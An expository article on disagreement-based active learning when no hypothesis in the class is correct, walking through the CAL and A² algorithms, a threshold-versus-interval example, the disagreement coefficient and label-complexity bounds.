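# Disagreement-based active learning when no hypothesis in the class is correct

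## What active learning is, and what it means for no hypothesis to be correct

Active learning is a form of supervised machine learning in which the algorithm chooses which examples a person will label. It suits problems where raw data are easy to collect but labelling takes a person's time. Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, gives the example of sorting web pages into news and everything else. A crawler can collect millions of pages very quickly, but a human has to read each page before labelling it.

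In disagreement-based active learning, the algorithm keeps every candidate rule that the labels so far have not eliminated, and it requests a new label only for an input on which two of those rules differ. The method goes back to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (1994), which assumed that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) dropped that assumption and introduced an algorithm called A². Hanneke's later *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* gave an algorithm that, to leading order, needs fewer labels than ordinary supervised learning for every class of rules.

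When no rule in the class is perfect, these guarantees ensure only that the learned rule is close to the best available one, which can itself be wrong. This matters most when people also use the disagreement test to decide when a machine may act alone. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, notes that in medicine it is often preferable to defer high-risk decisions to human experts when a classifier is uncertain. If "uncertain" means that the surviving rules disagree, safety depends on how often those rules are right when they agree.

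### Hypotheses, labels and error

An input x is one item to classify, and its label y is "yes" or "no". A hypothesis is a rule that gives every input a label. The hypothesis class H is the fixed set of rules the learner chooses from. Inputs come at random from some distribution, and a person (often called an "oracle" in the literature) supplies an input's label on request.

The error rate of a hypothesis, err(h), is the probability that h(x) differs from y on a fresh random input. The best-in-class hypothesis h* is the member of H with the lowest error rate, ν. The learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error is at most ν + ε, where ε is the excess error the user will tolerate.

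A problem is realizable if ν = 0, so that some hypothesis in H is never wrong. A guarantee is agnostic if it assumes nothing about how the labels arise. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) explains that the agnostic goal has to be relative because the labels may be unrelated to the inputs. There may then be no hypothesis that predicts well, so a learner can promise only to do almost as well as the best one in the class.

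The standard illustration uses thresholds on a line, which are rules of the form "yes if x is at least t". If some threshold is perfect, a passive learner, which takes labels on randomly drawn inputs, needs about 1/ε of them, because the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" must shrink to a width of about ε. An active learner can draw the same 1/ε inputs without labels and sort them. Their hidden labels must be a run of "no" followed by a run of "yes", so the learner can find the switch by binary search. It asks for the label of the median point, which settles the labels of half the points, and repeats on the other half. This takes about log₂(1/ε) labels. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example where supervised learning needs a million labels and binary search needs about 20.

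For richer classes, the number of labels a passive learner needs grows with the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the hypotheses in H can label in every possible combination (for thresholds, d = 1). *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) gives the optimal rates for ordinary classes, up to constant factors, as (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case. For thresholds with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the two expressions come to roughly 400 and 40,000, so even a passive learner needs many more labels when no hypothesis is perfect.

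### The CAL algorithm

Binary search relies on the ordering of thresholds, and most classes have no such ordering. A learner can instead fit one rule to the labels so far and query the inputs nearest its boundary, but this can miss regions where the rule is wrong. Dasgupta gives an example on a line whose data fall into four clusters, with 90% of the data in the two outer ones. A small random sample probably comes entirely from the outer clusters, so the first boundary lands in the middle, and so does every later query. The learner never queries a small cluster to the left of its boundary, where the label is the opposite of what it predicts. It settles on a threshold with 5% error when another has 2.5%, and further labels do not help. Cohn and colleagues saw the same problem with a neural network learning a shape made of two triangles. The initial random sample contained no positive example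 from one triangle, and ten rounds of querying where the network's output was uncertain never found that triangle.

Their remedy was to track all the rules still in contention. The algorithm now goes by their initials, CAL, and it handles unlabelled inputs one at a time:

1. Start with V, the set of surviving hypotheses, equal to H.
2. Draw an unlabelled input x.
3. If every hypothesis in V gives x the same label, take that label as settled and move on without asking.
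4. Otherwise ask for the label, and delete from V every hypothesis that gives the other answer.

The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two members of V differ, and the agreement region is the rest. V is usually far too large to list, but Dasgupta describes a way to test whether an input x is in the disagreement region without listing V, for any class with a workable training procedure. The learner adds x to the data with the label "yes" and tries to fit a hypothesis without error, then does the same with the label "no" instead. If both attempts succeed, two members of V disagree about x, and the learner asks for its label.

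In the realizable case, CAL is safe because no label ever contradicts the perfect hypothesis. That hypothesis therefore always stays in V, and any label on which all of V agrees must be correct. A surviving hypothesis can therefore be wrong only inside the disagreement region, so, as Cohn and colleagues concluded, its error is at most the probability of that region. With thresholds and uniformly distributed inputs, a random query inside the region leaves between half and three quarters of it on average, so the number of labels still grows only like log(1/ε).

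All of this rests on the premise that H contains a rule which no label will ever contradict.

### An interval that no threshold can match

Suppose inputs are spread uniformly over [0,1] and H contains the rules "yes if x is at least t" for every t from 0 to 1. The intended concept c, the rule the designer wants learned, is "yes" exactly on [0.3, 0.9). For example, x could be a dose that works from 0.3 and becomes harmful at 0.9. The labellers understand c and answer every question correctly.

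No threshold can say "yes" in the middle and "no" at both ends. The error of the threshold at t depends on where t falls:

- For t up to 0.3, the rule wrongly says "yes" on [t, 0.3) and on [0.9, 1], so its error is 0.4 − t.
- For t between 0.3 and 0.9, it misses [0.3, t) and is still wrong on [0.9, 1], so its error is t − 0.2.
- For t from 0.9 to 1, it misses the whole interval and wrongly says "yes" on [t, 1], so its error is 1.6 − t.

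The error falls from 0.4 at t = 0 to 0.1 at t = 0.3, rises to 0.7 at t = 0.9, and falls to 0.6 at t = 1, where the rule labels almost every point "no". So h* is the threshold t = 0.3, and ν = 0.1. All of this error comes from [0.9, 1], where h* predicts "yes" but the correct label is "no".

In this example, c and the rule behind the labels are the same interval, and h* is a different rule. The labels can also differ from c. Suppose the labellers misread their instructions and answer "no" on [0.3, 0.4). The rule behind the labels is then "yes" on [0.4, 0.9), h* moves to t = 0.4, and ν is still 0.1. But measured against c, that threshold is wrong on [0.3, 0.4) and [0.9, 1], a fifth of all inputs. No one could detect this from the labels alone. The definition of error compares a hypothesis with people's answers and does not involve c. Hanneke likewise describes the aim of the field as producing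 a classifier that would typically agree with the label the expert would give if asked.

Realizability closes only part of this gap. If ν = 0, h* matches the labels except on a set of probability zero, but it matches c only if the labelers answer as the designer would want.

ν can be above zero for two different reasons. One is noise, where people give mistaken or varying answers about the same input. The other is misspecification, where the rule behind the labels lies outside H, however careful the labellers are. The literature tends not to distinguish them. Balcan and colleagues list "class/target misfit" among the mechanisms that produce noise, along with randomness and adversarial labelling, and *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* describes ν as a measure of a problem's "noisiness". By that usage, the interval example has a noisiness of 0.1 even though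 all its labels are correct.

Now keep the same H, but let c be the threshold t = 0.3 and suppose labellers give the wrong answer one time in ten, independently at each request. Again h* is t = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, but h* now agrees with c on every input. Anyone who doubts its prediction at x = 0.95 can check it by asking ten people and taking the majority answer. In the interval example, all ten would answer "no" at 0.95, while h* predicts "yes".

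The two causes can also occur together. If the labellers in the interval example also give wrong answers 10% of the time, h* disagrees with the labels 10% of the time on the 90% of inputs where it matches c, and 90% of the time on the other 10%. This gives ν = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the total alone does not show how much of the error comes from the labellers.

### How CAL loses the best threshold

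When CAL runs on the interval example with correct labels throughout, V initially holds every threshold, and practically all of [0,1] is in dispute. Queries below 0.3 get the answer "no", which removes only thresholds at or below the queried point, so h* survives them. The first query in [0.3, 1] decides the outcome. It is equally likely to fall anywhere in that interval, because all of it is still in dispute.

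With probability 6/7, the queried point falls in [0.3, 0.9), the answer is "yes", and CAL deletes every threshold above that point. The disagreement region then lies below 0.9, so CAL never queries a point in [0.9, 1]. The labels switch only once below 0.9, so CAL converges to t = 0.3 as it would in a realizable problem.

With probability 1/7 the query falls in [0.9, 1], say at 0.95. The labeller correctly answers "no". Every threshold up to 0.95 classifies that point as "yes", so CAL deletes them all, including h*. The remaining thresholds lie between 0.95 and 1, so every later query falls in that range and gets the answer "no". The learner converges on t = 1, which misses the entire interval it was meant to find and has an error of 0.6. Averaged over the two outcomes, the final error is about 0.17, and more labels do not reduce it.

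Balcan and colleagues identify the general difficulty, which is that a hypothesis that performs badly on the inputs the learner queries may still be the best one over the whole input distribution. After the bad query, CAL queries only the top of the range, where h* is always wrong and the threshold t = 1 is always right. Over the whole of [0,1], h* has an error rate of 0.1 and t = 1 has an error rate of 0.6.

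CAL also gives no sign that anything has gone wrong. It requests a label only where hypotheses in V disagree, so at least one of them matches whichever label comes back. V therefore never becomes empty, and its members fit every label collected. As labels come in, the disagreement region shrinks towards nothing, which in a realizable problem would prove that the error is close to zero. Here the region shrinks in both runs, but the error is 0.6 in the bad run and 0.1 in the good one.

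Label noise can also make the learner eliminate h*. If each answer is independently wrong with probability 0.1, h* survives k queries with probability 0.9^k, which is about 35% after ten queries and 12% after twenty. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, identify the same problem in a different learner that eliminates hypotheses after a single conflicting label, so one wrong label makes it permanently reject the true hypothesis. They add that if a learner's queries are predictable, an adversary can place errors at the points it will query.

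Misspecification can produce that kind of bad luck without an adversary. Plain binary search, starting at 0.5, happens to get the running example right because 0.5 lies inside the interval. If the interval is changed to [0.4, 0.6), the best threshold becomes t = 1, with error 0.2. But the correct "yes" at 0.5 eliminates t = 1, and the search finishes at t = 0.4, which has twice the error.

The problem in each case is step 4, which lets a single label eliminate a hypothesis. A² still queries only in the disagreement region, but it drops a hypothesis only when a batch of labels shows, with statistical confidence, that another hypothesis has a lower error rate.

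## How the A² algorithm queries and eliminates

A² computes a lower and an upper bound on the error of every remaining hypothesis. It eliminates a hypothesis only when its lower bound is higher than some other hypothesis's upper bound. Balcan and colleagues describe the algorithm as a robust version of CAL.

### Bounds in place of single labels

After receiving a batch of labels, the learner can count how often each hypothesis gets them wrong. The observed error rate differs from the true one by chance, so A² uses a subroutine to compute a lower bound LB(h) and an upper bound UB(h) on the true error rate of each hypothesis h. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the bounds hold for every hypothesis in H at the same time.

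The bounds have to hold for all hypotheses together because A² picks out the ones that look best and worst on the sample. In a large class, some hypotheses will look good or bad by luck. Learning theory supplies suitable bounds for any class with a finite VC dimension, whatever the distribution of inputs and labels. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, takes the observed error rate plus or minus

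G = 1/m + √[(ln(4/δ′) + d ln(2em/d)) / m],

where m is the number of labels and e ≈ 2.718. For thresholds (d = 1) and δ′ = 0.05, it takes about 6,000 labels to bring G down to 0.05.

While the batch is small, the ranges are so wide that they all overlap and every hypothesis survives. In the running example, the worst threshold (t = 0.9) has an error of 0.7 and the best (t = 0.3) has an error of 0.1. If the observed error rates equal the true ones, their ranges separate only when G falls below 0.3, which takes about 130 labels. A single "no" at 0.95 could make CAL eliminate h*, whereas A² counts it as one mistake among at least 130 labels.

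### The steps of the algorithm

The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Set V equal to H, and let R be its disagreement region.
2. Draw unlabelled inputs at random, discard any that fall outside R, and request labels for a batch of the others.
3. Compute LB(h) and UB(h) for every h in V. These are bounds on the error inside R, since all the labels come from there.
4. Find the smallest upper bound, and drop every hypothesis whose lower bound exceeds it.
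5. Take the gap between the smallest upper bound and the smallest lower bound, and multiply it by the mass of R, which is the probability that a random input falls in R. If the product is at most ε, stop and return the hypothesis with the smallest upper bound.
6. If the disagreement region of the survivors now has less than half the mass of R, make it the new R, discard the labels collected so far, and start a new round at step 2. Otherwise keep R and the labels, and return to step 2 for a larger batch.

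In the original pseudocode, each new batch contains one more than twice the number of labels already in the sample, so the total runs 1, 4, 13, 40 and so on. The sample grows quickly, so A² computes the bounds only a few times per round.

R stays fixed during a round because, as Hanneke explains, the formula for the bounds assumes independent draws from a single distribution. If the region changed after every label, as it does in CAL, each label would come from a slightly different distribution. A² therefore keeps R fixed until it can shrink the region substantially, then shrinks it and empties the sample. This wastes some labels, because the algorithm may still be sampling parts of R where the surviving hypotheses already agree.

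Other versions finish differently. Hanneke's has a fixed label budget, and a recent reset may leave very few labels in the last sample, so it returns the hypothesis from the step with the tightest bound on excess error. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes a version that uses a weaker exit condition, then labels one last batch and picks the surviving hypothesis with the lowest estimated error on that batch.

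The learner can estimate the mass of R to any desired precision from unlabelled data, because checking whether two surviving hypotheses disagree about an input doesn't require its label. Finding inputs to query takes more unlabelled data as R shrinks. When R has a mass of 0.04, only about one random input in 25 falls inside it, so collecting 6,000 labels requires about 150,000 unlabelled inputs.

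Computation is a bigger obstacle. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that checking for disagreement among all the remaining hypotheses can be very slow, and they leave open whether any class allows an efficient version. Hanneke suggests representing V by the list of constraints that step 4 has imposed so far. The learner then doesn't have to store V, but it must still search for hypotheses that meet those constraints.

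### Why the agreement region drops out of the comparison

The learner wants low error over all inputs, but after the first round it sees labels only from part of them. The proof that this is enough starts by splitting a hypothesis's error into two parts:

err(h) = err(h | R) × P(R) + err(h | outside R) × (1 − P(R)).

Here P(R) is the mass of R, err(h | R) is the error rate of h on inputs inside R, and err(h | outside R) is its error rate on the rest.

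Outside R, all survivors give the same label to every input, so they are all right on the same inputs and wrong on the same inputs. The second term is therefore the same number for every survivor, and it cancels when the learner compares two of them:

err(h) − err(h′) = P(R) × [err(h | R) − err(h′ | R)].

Of two survivors, the one with the lower error inside R also has the lower error overall. The second term doesn't affect the ranking, however large it is, so the learner can rank the survivors without knowing it.

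Balcan and colleagues write that A² can "safely" eliminate a region on which all the surviving hypotheses agree. This is safe for choosing among the survivors, because a label from outside R counts equally for or against all of them, but the label might still show that they are all wrong at that point.

The cancellation works only for hypotheses that agree outside R. CAL's bad run fails this condition because it queries only above 0.95, while h* and t = 1 also disagree on all of [0.3, 0.95), where h* is right on most inputs. A² avoids this by moving to a smaller region only when all remaining hypotheses agree everywhere outside it.

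The same equation explains how A² saves labels. Dividing both sides by P(R) shows that a difference in overall error is 1/P(R) times as large inside R. In the running example, the thresholds 0.3 and 0.31 differ in error by one percentage point over all inputs, five points within [0.2, 0.4), and 25 points within [0.28, 0.32). The number of labels needed for bounds of a given width does not depend on the region, so as R shrinks, A² can use the same number of labels to distinguish hypotheses whose overall errors are closer together.

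### Why the best hypothesis survives

Suppose that all the bounds hold. In the first round h* has the lowest error in V, so it also has the lowest error inside R. For every other hypothesis h in V,

LB(h*) ≤ err(h* | R) ≤ err(h | R) ≤ UB(h).

The lower bound on the error of h* therefore cannot exceed the smallest upper bound, so step 4 keeps h*. In the next round, h* still has the lowest overall error among the survivors. By the cancellation above, it also has the lowest error inside the new R, and the same argument applies.

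A² computes its bounds many times, and each computation can fail. It therefore limits the failure probability of the k-th computation to δ/(k(k + 1)). These limits add up to δ, so all the bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the limits for the first three computations are about 2.5%, 0.8% and 0.4%.

A² returns the hypothesis with the smallest upper bound on error inside R, so its error there is at most that bound. The error of h* inside R is at least the smallest lower bound, so the two errors differ by at most the gap in step 5. Multiplying this difference by P(R) gives the difference in overall error. A² stops only when the gap times P(R) is at most ε, so the overall error of the returned hypothesis is within ε of that of h*.

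This gives the correctness theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ, A² either returns a hypothesis with error at most ν + ε or never stops. The theorem holds for every hypothesis class, every distribution of inputs and labels, and every valid way of computing the bounds, assuming only that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. With standard bounds, which tighten as labels accumulate, A² does stop. The proof does not depend on why h* and the labels differ, so the theorem applies both to careless labellers and to a class that does not contain the right rule.

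### The running example, round by round

The intended concept is still the interval [0.3, 0.9), and h* is the threshold t = 0.3 with ν = 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that observed error rates equal true ones and that the bounds are the error rate plus or minus 0.05, with lower bounds no less than zero. Let ε be 0.005.

In the first round, every threshold is in V and R is all of [0,1]. The smallest upper bound is that of h*, 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. A threshold survives if its lower bound is at most 0.15, which means its error is at most 0.2. The error reaches 0.2 at t = 0.2 and t = 0.4, on either side of h*, so the thresholds in [0.2, 0.4] survive.

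These thresholds disagree only about inputs in [0.2, 0.4), which becomes the new R. There the correct label is "no" below 0.3 and "yes" from 0.3 on, so t = 0.3 fits every label A² collects from now on.

A² never again samples outside the new R, in the agreement region, where all the surviving hypotheses predict "no" below 0.2 and "yes" from 0.4 to 1. These predictions are wrong only on [0.9, 1], which has a mass of 0.1. The agreement region has a mass of 0.8, so the error rate there is 12.5%.

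In the second round a threshold t has an error of |t − 0.3|/0.2 inside R. The smallest upper bound is 0.05, so a threshold survives if its error inside R is at most 0.1. That leaves the thresholds in [0.28, 0.32]. In the third round the product in step 5 falls below ε, and A² returns t = 0.3.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region R | [0, 1] | [0.2, 0.4) | [0.28, 0.32) |
| Mass of R | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
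| Error of t = 0.3 inside R | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Error of t = 0.3 outside R | none | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Smallest upper bound minus smallest lower bound | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mass times gap | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The overall error of t = 0.3 is 0.1 in every round. In round 2, for example, it is 0 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.8.

These figures would be less exact with real samples, because observed errors can differ from true errors by up to 0.05 while the bounds still hold. The survivors of the first round could then range from 0.1 to 0.5, but [0.9, 1] would still be in the agreement region. A real run would also finish the first round sooner, because A² moves on once the disagreement region has halved, and bounds of about ±0.125 are enough for that in this example.

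Ignoring the gradual reduction in the permitted failure probability, Hanneke's formula gives about 6,000 labels for each round of this trace and about 18,000 for the run. A passive learner using the same formula would need bounds of ±0.0025 over all of [0,1], which would take about 3.4 million labels. A sharper formula for the bounds would lower both figures.

The first round's labels contain evidence of the shared mistake. About 600 of the 6,000 labels come from [0.9, 1], and all of them are "no", although every threshold that survives the round predicts "yes" there. These labels count equally against each surviving threshold, so they don't affect how those thresholds rank against each other. A² discards them with the rest of the sample when the round ends.

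Researchers usually expect active learners to meet a different kind of error. Balcan and colleagues call most active learning strategies "noise seeking" because the most informative inputs lie near the boundary between the two labels, where labels also tend to be least reliable. *Active Learning*, a set of lecture slides for a machine-learning course, attributes this partly to a mismatch between the inputs and the hypothesis class. The mismatch has the opposite effect in the running example, where the labels near 0.3 have no noise and all the errors lie far from where A² ends up querying.

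If ν = 0.1 came instead from labellers who give the wrong answer 10% of the time about a true threshold at 0.3, the region would still close in on 0.3, but h* would get 10% of the labels wrong in every round. The noise would therefore be visible in the last batch, whereas in the interval example h* makes no errors there.

### How many labels the theorems promise

Balcan and colleagues first show that A² is never much worse than passive learning. Let m be the number of labels a passive learner needs to bring the upper and lower bounds on every hypothesis's error rate within ε of each other. If the first region never halves, A² stops after about m labels. If it does halve, an error inside the new region counts for at most half as much overall, so the bounds can be twice as far apart, which takes at most m/2 labels. The next round takes at most m/4, and so on, for a total of at most 2m. Because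 A² computes the bounds many times, each computation needs a somewhat smaller failure probability, which raises m by logarithmic factors. If d is the VC dimension, the total is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², again up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem does not guarantee that A² needs fewer labels than a passive learner that uses the same bounds. Hanneke's later algorithm is guaranteed to reduce the leading term of the label count by a factor proportional to ν.

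For thresholds, two further theorems show when A² saves labels. If ν is below ε/16, A² needs only about log(1/ε) labels for any distribution of inputs, as binary search does, apart from factors that depend on δ and a very slowly growing function of 1/ε.

The proof shows that a fixed number of labels is enough to halve R. Even if all of h*'s mistakes fall inside R, its error there is at most ν/P(R), which is less than 1/16 as long as P(R) is above ε. At least half of R, by mass, lies towards its ends, where a threshold would disagree with h* on at least a quarter of R. Wherever the two disagree, one of them is wrong, so such a threshold has an error of at least 1/4 − ν/P(R) inside R. A fixed number of labels gives bounds tight enough to separate this error from that of h*. A² then drops all these thresholds, which halves R. About log₂(1/ε) halvings bring its mass down to ε.

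The condition on ν requires the user to accept an excess error more than sixteen times the error of the best hypothesis. Balcan and colleagues note that any constant above 8 would work in place of 16, but the condition would still be demanding. In the running example, ν is 0.1, so the logarithmic guarantee never applies, because ε would have to be above 1.6 and no error rate can exceed 1.

The paper also proves a logarithmic bound for linear separators, which divide inputs by a flat surface through the origin, when the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions. The algorithm then uses on the order of d² log(1/ε) labels, up to logarithmic factors in d and δ. This bound requires ν to be below ε/(16√d), an even stricter condition.

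If ν is above ε, the other threshold theorem applies, and A² needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors. For example, suppose the correct answer is "no" below 0.2 and "yes" from 0.4 on, and labels between 0.2 and 0.4 are coin flips. Every threshold in [0.2, 0.4] then has an error of 0.1, so ν = 0.1. No number of labels will show that one of these thresholds is better than another, so the region's mass stays at 0.2, or 2ν. A² can stop only when the gap between its bounds is down to ε/(2ν). Since halving the gap takes about four times as many labels, the number of labels grows as (2ν/ε)². A passive learner has to bring the gap down to ε itself, which takes a number of labels that grows as 1/ε². With ν = 0.1, A² needs about 1/25 as many labels as a passive learner, but both need 100 times as many when ε becomes ten times smaller.

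Balcan and colleagues note that this matches a lower bound by Kääriäinen, so no active learner given only ν can improve on ν²/ε² in the worst case. Particular problems can be much easier. The interval example has the same ν as the coin-flip example, but its region keeps shrinking because all the errors lie outside it, and making ε ten times smaller adds only about one round to the trace. A small number of queries therefore isn't evidence that ν is small, since A² also finishes quickly when the errors lie outside the region where it still queries labels.

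### Choosing a classifier without knowing its error

For some classes, A² can choose a hypothesis whose error rate is within ε of the best, using fewer labels than it would take to estimate that error rate to within ε. Balcan and colleagues call this consequence of their analysis "almost contradictory".

This is possible because choosing between survivors requires only the first term of the decomposition, the error inside R. Knowing how often the chosen hypothesis is wrong also requires the second term, and A² stops collecting information about that term once it leaves the first region. By the end of the trace, A² has established that t = 0.3 is within 0.002 of the best threshold. But only the first-round labels were drawn from the whole of [0,1], and they place the error of t = 0.3 between 0.05 and 0.15.

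A² needs far fewer labels than random sampling when ε is small. Estimating an error rate of about 0.1 to within 0.005, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 14,000 labels on random inputs, slightly fewer than the 18,000 in the trace, because estimating the error of a single fixed threshold is easier than bounding the errors of all thresholds together. If ε is 0.0005 instead, the trace needs a fourth round, for a total of about 24,000 labels, while estimating the error to within 0.0005 takes about 1.4 million.

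A second concept shows that the later rounds reveal little about a threshold's overall error. Let the correct answer be "yes" on all of [0.3, 1], so that t = 0.3 is never wrong. With the same idealised bounds, the smallest upper bound in the first round is 0.05, and a threshold survives if its error is at most 0.1. The survivors are again the thresholds in [0.2, 0.4]. From then on, the regions and correct labels match those in the interval example, and A² returns t = 0.3 with the same guarantee. Its error is zero here and 10% for the interval, but only the labels that A² discarded after the first round could distinguish the two cases.

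The designer can remove even that evidence by starting with a smaller class. Suppose past experience suggests the right threshold is between 0.2 and 0.4, and H contains only those thresholds. They all agree outside [0.2, 0.4) from the start, so A² never asks for a label there. It still returns a threshold whose error is within ε of the lowest in H, as the correctness theorem guarantees. But the theorem would also hold if every prediction outside [0.2, 0.4) were wrong, which would make ν at least 0.8. Anyone who lets the system act wherever the surviving thresholds agree would then be relying on predictions that A² had never checked against a label.

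## The disagreement coefficient and the number of labels needed

A² saves labels only if its disagreement region shrinks, and for some classes the region stays large even when every surviving hypothesis is close to h*. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how large the region can be when the surviving hypotheses are within a given distance of h*. Hanneke introduced θ in a 2007 analysis of A² and found that it characterises the algorithm's worst-case performance for any given class, input distribution and ν.

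### Definition and worked values

The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they label a random input differently. Let B(h*, r) be the set of hypotheses in H within distance r of h*, and let DIS(B(h*, r)) be the set of inputs on which at least two of them differ. Then

θ(r₀) = sup over r > r₀ of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r,

where "sup" means the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. Written alone, θ means the value at r₀ = 0.

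Each hypothesis in B(h*, r) differs from h* on at most a fraction r of the inputs, but different hypotheses can differ from it on different inputs. The ratio is the probability that at least one of them differs from h* on a random input, divided by r. Since that probability is at most 1, θ(r₀) is at most 1/r₀.

In the running example, h* is the threshold t = 0.3 and inputs are uniform. The thresholds within distance r of h* run from 0.3 − r to 0.3 + r, so they disagree on a region of mass 2r, and θ = 2. θ is at most 2 under any other input distribution, because the disputed inputs on each side of h* have mass at most r.

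Let H contain every interval on [0,1], and let h* have width w. If r is smaller than w, any interval within distance r of h* must overlap it, and its ends are shifted by at most r in total. The disputed inputs therefore lie within r of either end of h*, and their mass is at most 4r. If r is slightly larger than w, a tiny interval anywhere on the line is within distance r of h*, because the two differ only on h* itself and on the tiny interval. All of [0,1] is then in dispute, and the ratio of disputed mass to r is about 1/w. So θ is about max(4, 1/w). The intended concept [0.3, 0.9) has width 0.6, so a designer who chose intervals instead of thresholds would have had ν = 0 and θ = 4. For an interval of width 0.01, θ is 100.

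If h* is the empty interval, which labels everything "no", every interval of width r is within distance r of it. The disagreement region is therefore all of [0,1] for every r, and θ(r₀) = 1/r₀. A disagreement-based learner has no advantage over a passive one here. After any number of "no" answers, V still contains every interval that fits between two queried points, so practically every new input is in the disagreement region and the learner requests its label. Even a learner that could choose its queries freely would need about 1/ε of them to rule out every interval of width ε.

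Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman warn against reading too much into 1/ε bounds of this kind. If h* is empty, a learner that predicts "no" until it sees a "yes" is correct from the start, although it cannot know this. If h* has positive width w, random queries will find a "yes" after about 1/w labels, and two binary searches will then locate the ends with about 2 log₂(1/ε) more. The 1/w term can be large, but it does not grow as ε shrinks. Their result is asymptotic, so it doesn't help someone who needs to know after 500 labels whether a rare interval exists.

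Linear separators through the origin, with inputs uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, fall between these extremes. Two separators at an angle α disagree on a share α/π of the sphere, so those within distance r of h* are tilted by at most πr. Because they can tilt in any direction, the region where they disagree is a band around the whole boundary of h*. In high dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies within about 1/√d of any given equator. The band therefore contains a share of about r√(2πd) of the sphere when r is small, so θ is about 2.5√d. In 100 dimensions, the separators that each differ from h* on at most 1% of inputs together disagree on about a quarter of all inputs.

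### From distance to region mass

Suppose the labels so far have eliminated every hypothesis with an error above ν + s. The following steps bound the mass of the remaining disagreement region:

1. Wherever a survivor h differs from h*, one of the two is wrong. The distance between them is therefore at most err(h) + err(h*), which is at most 2ν + s.
2. All the survivors therefore belong to B(h*, 2ν + s).
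3. By the definition of θ, the region on which they disagree has a mass of at most θ(2ν + s).

In the realizable case, the bound on the probability of the disagreement region is θs, where s is the excess error of the surviving hypotheses. Each time the learner halves s, it also halves this bound, so the next halving takes about as many labels as the last. Reaching excess error ε takes about log₂(1/ε) halvings.

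If ν is positive, the bound never falls below 2θν, however small s becomes. The region can in fact stop shrinking at a mass of this order. In the earlier example with coin-flip labels between 0.2 and 0.4, θ is 2 and ν is 0.1, so the bound approaches 0.4, and the region's mass stays at 0.2.

The interval example has the same θ and ν, and so the same bound, but its disagreement region keeps shrinking. Step 1 allows for all the errors of h and h* to fall where the two differ, whereas the surviving thresholds in that example make the same errors on [0.9, 1]. A positive ν can stop the region from shrinking only if some of the errors fall where the surviving hypotheses still disagree.

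### The agnostic label bound

A difference of s in overall error becomes a difference of s/P(R) inside the region R. If a learner bounds the error of each hypothesis separately, as A² does, it needs on the order of d(P(R)/s)² labels to detect that difference. Substituting θ(2ν + s) for P(R) gives

dθ²(2ν + s)²/s².

The square on θ is avoidable. The next major advance after A², in Hanneke's account, was an algorithm by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, which reduced the dependence on θ. When a learner compares two hypotheses on the same labels, only the inputs on which they differ affect the comparison. By step 1, these inputs make up at most (2ν + s)/P(R) of the region. The variance of the difference between the two observed error rates shrinks in the same proportion, and so does the number of labels, which falls to the order of

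d(2ν + s)P(R)/s² ≤ dθ(2ν + s)²/s².

By the time s reaches ε, this is of order dθ(ν²/ε² + 1), and the earlier stages contribute a further logarithmic term. Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, quote the full bound from Hanneke's 2014 survey. Up to a constant factor, it is

θ · (ν²/ε² + log(1/ε)) · (d log θ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)).

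Evaluating θ at r₀ = ν + ε is enough, because the radius 2ν + s is at least ν + ε whenever s ≥ ε.

For thresholds with ν = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first bracket is 100 + 4.6 and the second is about 5.2. With θ = 2, the bound is about 1,100 labels before the constant factor. If ν were zero, it would be about 48. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises the bound about a hundredfold, to roughly 112,000, when ν = 0.1, but only to about 78 when ν = 0.

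The fair comparison is with a passive learner facing the same ν. The earlier figure of 40,000 labels came from a formula that has to cover every possible ν, and passive learning is cheaper when ν is small. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) settles the passive cost for every fixed ν, up to constants. That cost is of order

ν(d + log(1/δ))/ε² + (d + log(1/δ))/ε,

which comes to about 4,400 in this example.

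The leading terms of the active and passive bounds are proportional to θν²/ε² and ν/ε², so their ratio is θν, ignoring logarithms. The disagreement region can also stop shrinking when its probability mass is of order θν. With θ = 2 and ν = 0.1, active learning needs about a fifth as many labels as passive learning. The coefficient θ, evaluated at radius ν + ε, is at most 1/(ν + ε), so θν never exceeds 1. When θν is close to 1, however, the disagreement region may continue to contain almost every input, and active learning loses its advantage.

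### Lower bounds from two hypotheses

The ν²/ε² term does not come from a weakness in A² or its successors. Suppose H contains only two hypotheses, which disagree on a region A of mass 0.21 and are both always correct elsewhere. Inside A, each label independently agrees with h* with probability 0.524. The error of h* is then 0.10, and that of the other hypothesis is 0.11.

If ε is just under 0.01, the learner has to identify h*. Labels from outside A don't help with this, and each label from inside A matches the better hypothesis with probability 52.4% and the other with probability 47.6%. The learner needs about 1,200 labels from A to tell which hypothesis is better with 95% confidence. In general, A has a mass of about 2ν, and the probability that a label in A matches the better hypothesis exceeds one half by about ε/(4ν). The number of labels needed grows as the inverse square of this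 excess, so it is of order ν²/ε².

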